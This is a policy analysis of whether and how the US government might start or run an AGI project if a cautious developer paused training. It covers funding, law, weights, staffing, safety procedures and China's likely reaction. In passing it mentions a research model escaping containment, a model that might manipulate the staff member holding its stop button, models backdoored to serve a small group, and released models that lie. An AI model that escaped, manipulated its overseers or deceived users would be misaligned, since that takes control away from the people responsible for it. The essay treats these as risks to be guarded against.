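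Washington could still use its power to block sales as a bargaining tool, by telling a paused company that it could not sell its existing models until it resumed training. This would hurt the company, which would depend on those sales while training was stopped. But carrying out the threat would also deprive the government's own contractors and other American businesses of the models, and a judge might ask what resuming training had to do with export control.

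### Money, chips and power

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) gives a method for estimating what a state AGI project might cost. It describes a hypothetical "runway", a period in which researchers have solved the basic scientific problems and the remaining ones are clear enough that a huge engineering effort could finish the job within a few years. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4 percent of American economic output in their peak years, a share equal to about $80 billion in 2020.

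American output in 2026 is about $32 trillion, and 0.4 percent of that is $128 billion. The table compares this with other sums.

| | Dollars a year | Share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share, applied to 2026 | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| AI investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google in 2026 (the estimate Luong cited) | More than $400 billion | More than 1.25% |
| Pentagon's request for the Defense Production Act in 2027 | $30.4 billion | 0.1% |

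Four companies are investing at more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak rate. In 2020, when no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, Levin and Maas thought a project on that scale would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". They defined a sprint as a project 10 to 100 times bigger than existing ones. The four companies now invest an average of about $100 billion a year each, so even the smallest sprint, at ten times one company's investment, would cost about $1 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of output.

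The comparison makes a state project look a little harder than it is. Much of the companies' money goes into data centers that serve paying customers, and a project with no customers wouldn't need those. For $128 billion a year, the government could probably buy a serious training program. But private investors are already funding the race to AGI, so each federal dollar would speed up development less than it would have in 2020.

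The Defense Production Act can't supply the money. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for it since 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Pentagon's much larger request for 2027 is for purposes such as chemicals, minerals and munitions. In October the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million under the Act for oil refineries, about what the four technology companies spend on AI in three hours.

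A program also couldn't start quickly under the current stopgap law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* summarizes a standard provision that bars the Pentagon from using stopgap money to start new programs or enter multiyear contracts, which the commission's proposal depended on. On December 3, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported plans to combine another stopgap with the annual defense bill. It also noted that Democrats will control the House from January 3, so a president would need support from both parties to get $128 billion a year for an AGI race.

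The government could get chips and electricity more easily than money, and without the cautious developers' help. The DX rating the commission requested would give a federal program priority for new hardware, and the government could rent existing data centers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If a cautious developer stopped training, some of the chips it rents might become available. Levin and Maas point out that computing can be spread over many sites, so the government would not need to build a central site like Los Alamos.

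### Model weights and know-how

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and train it further. The government normally buys access to a model and leaves the weights with the company. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) concludes from the Anthropic dispute that the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring rights in military AI is conflicted.

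If the government did get a paused company's weights, it would have the best model of that month, but not necessarily the training data, the code or the knowledge of which experiments had failed. That knowledge is mostly in people's heads, and some of it would be at rival companies too.

Washington could also build on Amazon's Ergo model for free, and no company could prevent this because the weights are already published. A government project that began with Ergo would start about six months behind the frontier. It could catch up if the leading companies had all stopped training, but it might never do so if they were still going.

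### Staff, and the machines that might replace them

The Defense Production Act's priority power excludes "contracts of employment", so officials can use it to order a company to do a job but not to order a researcher to do it. The Act's only provision for staffing is a pool of volunteer executives. The government would have to recruit researchers, as John Wheeler did for the hydrogen bomb when Hans Bethe and others stayed away.

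A government project would have some advantages in recruiting. Researchers at rival companies might join out of patriotism or because the project had the most chips, and contractors could pay them more than civil servants earn. But a secret project would normally require security clearances, which non-citizens rarely get, and many AI researchers are not American citizens. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers have already asked for tools to slow AI down. They seem unlikely to volunteer for a race, though some might join in the hope of making it safer.

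In June 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen described the limits on Washington's power over AI. Andrew Curran, an online AI commentator, replied that automated researchers could remove those limits. His reply is most convincing about staff. Suppose a frontier program needs the work of 1,000 researchers. If AI could do half of it, the government would need 500 people, and if AI could do 90 percent, it would need 100. A government that couldn't recruit 1,000 good researchers might well recruit 100, in which case it would matter much less if a cautious developer's staff refused to join.

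Automation wouldn't help much with the other limits. Congress would still have to provide the money, and *Youngstown* would still apply. In some ways the government would depend on the companies more, because they own the automated researchers.

The government might be able to get those researchers by ordering priority access to an existing model, which is the easiest kind of order to defend in court. A company that has stopped training usually goes on selling the models it has, so officials could buy that access and set the model to work on building its successor. If the company's terms of sale forbade this, the argument would be much like February's dispute over Claude without its contractual limits, in which Rozenshtein thought the government had a slight edge.

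A cautious developer that worries about a state race should therefore consider what its existing models can do, as well as whether to train new ones. Pausing training while selling a model that can do most of an AI researcher's job is a weaker form of restraint than it looks.

### What is within reach

| Form of state involvement | If one cautious developer stands aside | If every leading company stops |
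|---|---|---|
| Rules and licenses | Possible now, as the June order showed | Possible, but they can't restart training |
| Contracts and priority orders | Possible within months if Congress pays | Only weaker companies are left to hire |
| Public ownership of shares | Possible by agreement or a new law | Same, but a minority stake can't force a restart |
| Public-private consortium | Possible with the remaining companies | Possible only if paused companies agree |
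| Government-run project | Possible, but slower than hiring a rival | Possible with a large appropriation, starting about six months behind |
| Nationalization with private rivals forbidden | Needs Congress and an enormous payment | Same, and the staff could still leave |

If one company pauses, the government can fairly easily build up the others, and a state-funded race is the kind of AGI project most clearly within its reach. Without the paused company, the project would lose some talent and perhaps a few months. The Super Intelligence Force could coordinate such an effort, but Congress would have to fund it.

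Title VII of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements with the government's approval. In March 2020 Trump delegated the authority to approve these agreements so that companies could cooperate on medical supplies. Officials could use it to form a consortium that combines the remaining developers' work. They might also use it to protect a joint pause, if they could argue that the pause served national defense.

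If every leading company paused, a government-run project would have an unusual advantage because the American frontier would stop advancing. Suppose, for illustration, that the government took nine months to secure funding and hire people, then trained at the industry's normal pace from an open model six months behind the frontier. It would catch up with the paused companies after 15 months, which is within a two-year joint pause but long after a three-month one would have ended.

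## Whether a government project would be less careful than the companies it passed over

People who fear a state race usually assume that the government would be more reckless than the companies. It is fairer to compare a government project with the paused company's rivals than with the paused company itself. The rivals would still be training, and without a government project they would build the next frontier models. The project would almost certainly be less careful than the paused company, since a developer can hardly do anything more careful than stop training.

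How careful a government project would be also depends on whether it replaces its rivals or competes with them. A project that absorbed or closed every other American developer would end the domestic race, while a crash program that ran alongside them would add another competitor, probably a hurried one. Most of the published analysis is about a single project, but people usually fear a crash program.

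### Forethought's doubts about a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, considers what would happen if Washington merged all Western AGI projects or closed all but the leading one. It compares having one project with having several on racing, security and concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. Forethought thinks the safety gain might be modest, because regulation could also restrain several competing companies. It also thinks competition sometimes helps safety, as when companies examine each other's models for faults or publish safety research to look responsible.

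The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling American chips would speed up the work, and a longer lead would give the project more time to slow down later. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought also warns that slowing down at the crucial time might become politically harder, even with a bigger lead, if beating China was part of the reason for centralizing. This is the note's best argument for fearing a reckless state project, but it is a plausible guess about politics, with no example to support it.

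On security, a single project would give thieves fewer systems to attack, and it could use the government's best protection. It would also attract more determined thieves, and sooner. Forethought thinks Washington could protect several companies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that keeping a model's weights from a determined foreign state may be impossible without government help. That is a reason for the government to guard the companies, but it could do so without running them.

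Forethought concludes that centralizing AGI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very unsure. When several companies are at the frontier, outsiders with the right expertise can notice wrongdoing, and each company has a reason to sell its best models. A single project would have neither safeguard and would work closely with one president. Its staff could secretly train a model to favor a small group, which might then use it to seize power. Congress could write checks and balances into the project, but a later government could drop them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

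This danger is different from carelessness, since a project could test every model scrupulously and still leave a few officials with far too much power. Forethought expects centralizing to make no great difference to the risk of AI escaping human control. The authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) below 10 percent and accept that a higher estimate might change their answer. The note therefore offers limited support to someone who mainly fears accidents.

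Events since 2024 bear on two of its premises. Forethought considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing, but Congress had not done so by December 2026. However, OpenAI halted some training and Anthropic delayed its next model, which is modest evidence that competing companies can restrain themselves.

### Replies to Forethought

Readers raised several objections to the forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. One reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. More projects mean more draws, the reader argued, and if a single bad draw can ruin everything, the country should draw as few times as possible.

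The commenter mentions a 5 percent risk per draw as an example. Suppose that each project draws once, the draws are independent, and a state project in a hurry runs twice the normal risk. The chance of at least one disaster is then:

| Who is building | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| One careful project | 5% |
| One hurried state project, with no one else | 10% |
| Three careful companies | 14% |
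| Three careful companies and a hurried state project | 23% |

On these numbers, a state project could be twice as careless as each company and still be safer than three of them combined, but only if it replaced them. A crash program that left the companies running would be the worst option in the table. The table also makes the single project look safer than it should, because a real project would keep training new models, running the risk each time.

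A defender of the essay replied that one good project might save the others, since everyone could learn from a company that found a reliable way to align AI or showed by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking models. The commenter doubted that companies would share such knowledge with competitors. Later, the commenter pointed out that several companies had released models that plainly lied, and that customers kept using them because they were so capable. The defender agreed that this was a bad sign but did not expect a typical government-led project to do much better. By then the defender thought that two projects would probably be better than either one or six.

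The same urn reasoning applies to theft. In the commenter's example, a thief has a 50 percent chance of robbing a single project. If three companies split the thief's effort, each attempt might have a 33 percent chance of success, but the thief would have about a 70 percent chance of robbing at least one. These figures are invented too, and the example assumes that a model stolen from any one company would be equally useful.

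Another reader thought Forethought had missed the most important point, that a single project would greatly slow progress. The reader gave the example of nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s. Then one faction won most of the government money for ever larger versions of a single reactor design, and progress became very slow. The reader didn't consider the Manhattan Project a counterexample, because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it.

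Others answered that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and computers. Another reply estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which suggests that concentrating the funding did some harm. So fusion is a real example in support of the objection, though the cause of its slow progress is disputed.

The essay's defender was wary of the argument that a single project would be safer if it were slow, because bureaucracy slows down good safety work as well as dangerous work. If China were catching up, the people running a slow project might also be tempted to skip tests. The argument hardly applies to a crash program that left the companies running, since the companies would set the pace.

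One reader bluntly predicted that Trump would put someone in charge who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. This was a guess, and other readers disagreed with it. Trump called the fears a "hoax" in September 2026, which gives the prediction some support, but he has since signed a safety accord. A reckless appointee running a single project would matter more than a reckless chief executive does now, because there would be no competitor to do the work better.

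### Bostrom's alternative to a state project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AGI development in companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies, but it could still block a release or stop them from developing more advanced models. To make the promise believable, a company might put some of its data centers abroad or give a group of countries joint power to switch its data centers off.

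Bostrom thinks the present arrangement roughly resembles this model. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought it a little closer, but he would also like voting power spread widely. In one version, anyone in the world could buy ordinary shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes would go only to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

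He argues that a powerful company and a powerful government can each restrain the other, whereas a state project answers only to the government. He also argues that companies work in civil society, with more transparency and well-tested law, while a nationalized project would probably belong to the security services. The Manhattan Project supports his point about transparency. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Truman, who had been vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. But secrecy does not prove carelessness, and a project would need some secrecy to prevent theft.

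Wide ownership alone does not give anyone time for safety work. Bostrom writes that a leading developer may need to pause at a critical point, and that it has less room to do so when rivals are close behind. He therefore leaves open whether there should be several companies or a single one that the government licenses and protects. If there are several, a company that declines to build something harmful may leave the profit to another. A single company would resemble a state project, since a few people would decide when to stop. Bostrom expects events to move too fast for ordinary regulation. Much would then depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions, as it would in a government project.

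### How a state project could be safer

The best argument for state control is that ending the domestic race would remove the pressure to ship. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that companies have limited cash and impatient shareholders, and don't bear the full cost of the harm they cause. It argues that national projects are under pressure too, because countries hope to gain an advantage over each other, and it favors a joint project by the United States and its allies. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning against centralization, acknowledges that having many developers may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

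Barnett and Scher compared the risks of a US national project with those of lightly regulated private development. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as high for both, so they don't treat the national project as more accident-prone. They rated the risk of misuse as low for the national project and high for private development, because a national project could keep dangerous models from spreading. They rated the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high for the national project and medium for private development. These ratings are the judgment of two researchers who would prefer a worldwide halt.

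Hastings-Woodhouse describes in detail what a careful project would involve, without taking a position on whether to centralize. Its main advantage would be a single set of danger thresholds, with no competitor to undercut them. Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse read it in 2025, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

An emergency halt would work like this:

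1. A member of the technical staff, however junior, suspects that a model in training is dangerous and tells the person on duty, who stops the run. That person has had no contact with the model, so it can't have manipulated them.
2. Within about an hour, the staff member explains the concern to the project's compliance and risk teams.
3. If they find it credible, it goes within several more hours to the board and a senior official in the executive branch.
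4. If nobody has resolved it by then, the board decides whether the run resumes.

The board would also vote before each major step, such as pretraining or letting the project's own researchers use a new model. The technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. Resuming after a pause would take more than a simple majority. Other staff would work only on estimating the risk, so that the people who wanted to continue could not bias the estimates.

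Some of these ideas have been tried elsewhere. Toyota lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line. After the US government set up a channel for urgent intelligence in 1959, the time such reports took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one in the first year. It is uncertain whether such practices would transfer to AI. Regulators ask designers of nuclear reactors to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody knows how to calculate a comparable risk for a frontier model.

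Hastings-Woodhouse admits that convincing safety cases may be impossible for the most advanced models and concludes the project would probably have to pause. A state project that followed these rules might therefore pause, just as the company it had passed over did. Officials who had started the project because they couldn't accept a pause would have a strong reason to drop the rules.

Companies could adopt most of these features without federal action. The exceptions are common thresholds that bind everyone and a board with legal authority. Congress could create both by regulating private companies.

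### Hammond's project and Aguirre's

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed in the think tank's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) that the government study dangerous AI by building it. The government would compel the leading companies to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. Low-risk work would continue as before, while medium-risk work would need outside audits and closed weights. The companies could do the riskiest training only under official supervision, in government-owned data centers with no connection to outside networks.

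Hammond contrasts a government project with a pause. He wants public money to train models far more powerful than any company could profitably train, including some trained to be bad, so that researchers can see how AI fails before companies build models that powerful. If control proves impossible, he expects the project to supply "a non-speculative basis for shutting it all down".

Hammond put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money and thought several billion dollars would be enough for his plan to get far ahead of the market. Private companies now invest so much that getting ahead of them would be enormously expensive, though secure testing sites would still be affordable. The escape of OpenAI's research model in September 2026 strengthens his case for physically disconnecting dangerous models, but it also shows how much his plan depends on containment. A disconnected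 model can still talk to the people who run it, so Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the person with the stop button away from the model.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) opposes building AGI at all, defining it as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The essay proposes legal and hardware limits on computing power to prevent AGI, while still allowing "Tool AI", which can be very capable but stays under human control. In the chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre rejects a "reckless" Manhattan Project toward AGI in favor of an "Apollo project for controllable, secure, trustworthy systems".

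That project would develop security controls built into AI chips, rewrite existing software so that its security can be proved, and invest in AI for science. It would also work on mathematical proofs that an AI system has a given property, such as a working off switch. In 2025 such proofs were possible only for fairly short programs, but Aguirre expected AI to extend them.

We can tell little about how careful a project would be from its being called an Apollo program. Chessen and Martell (2025), writing for Lawfare, also prefer the moon program as a model, but their project is still a national effort to reach AGI. Aguirre's project would be much safer than a race because it avoids the most dangerous work, but for that reason it wouldn't satisfy officials who feared that China would get AGI first. Its science program resembles the Genesis Mission, so at least that part is politically realistic.

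### How the project begins

If alarm at the paused company's warning led to a government project, officials would want that company's staff and could also adopt its safety practices. Barnett and Scher suggest carrying over safety teams, model evaluations, internal attempts to break the safeguards, and commitments to stop if certain dangers appear. They want companies to improve these now so that a government project would inherit better ones. A cautious developer that did so would have some influence over the project even if it never joined.

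That early caution might not last. Barnett and Scher suggest that a project could begin as a partnership to protect the American lead and later become an attempt to gain a decisive advantage over other countries. The people who had raised the alarm could then be in a race they had tried to prevent.

If officials started a project because they thought the pause was handing the lead to China, it would mostly recruit researchers who thought the pause was a mistake, and Congress would judge it by its speed. The Livermore laboratory started in a similar way, because its backers thought Los Alamos was too slow. When a test went badly, the project's leaders might see the case for stopping as the argument they had already rejected. A junior employee's right to stop a run would be worth much less if nobody wanted to use it. This reasoning rests on incentives, but it seems sound.

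There is some historical evidence that fear of a rival makes a state project take more risks. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven the project to develop the bomb incautiously. For example, the project accepted a very small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the office that tracks foreign AI separate from the people building AGI, who might otherwise exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

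The assumption that a government project would be reckless is most plausible for the kind people fear most, a crash program to beat China that leaves out the cautious developer. Even that program might be no more reckless than private rivals in the same race. But it would add another hurried competitor unless the government shut the others down.

### How Beijing would read it

A foreign government would see much the same money, chips and secrecy whether Washington had taken over AI out of fear of the technology or fear of China. Barnett and Scher suggest tracking foreign projects by watching for AI experts who drop out of public view or stop publishing. Chinese intelligence could do the same. If the paused company's researchers moved to a classified site to study a dangerous model, the move would look a lot like a crash program.

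Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reports that Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a "Manhattan Project" approach to AI could backfire. Barnett and Scher list sabotage and war among the ways a national project could fail. No such project exists, so nobody has direct evidence of how China would respond to one.

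Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that if a national project stops for safety, the United States should tell China that it has paused, ideally offer evidence of the dangerous capability that China could check, and try to start treaty negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable in 1988, when they tested methods for monitoring each other's nuclear explosions while still competing. The hard part would be proving the danger without revealing how to build the system.

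Hammond's project would probably alarm Beijing whatever its purpose, because the US government would be training the most powerful models in the world. Aguirre's project looks less threatening, and his chip controls could help verify a treaty. But the RAND proposal for such controls, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, was mainly meant to strengthen American export restrictions, so China might see them as a way for the US to restrain it.

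Bostrom would let China buy shares and votes in the American companies. He says this would certainly not be enough at present to make rivals give up their own projects, though it might make them a little less urgent. A Chinese investor would also remember the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes sharing control more widely. Several democracies would run the project, with the United States holding 52 percent of the votes, and China could buy in later. The leader of each founding country could shut down the data centers. The author tentatively favored this over a purely American project but has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

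Chinese officials could interpret a private pause much more easily than a government project, since a company that stops training is plainly not racing. If a government project then began, they would probably assume that the race had resumed, whatever Washington said about safety.
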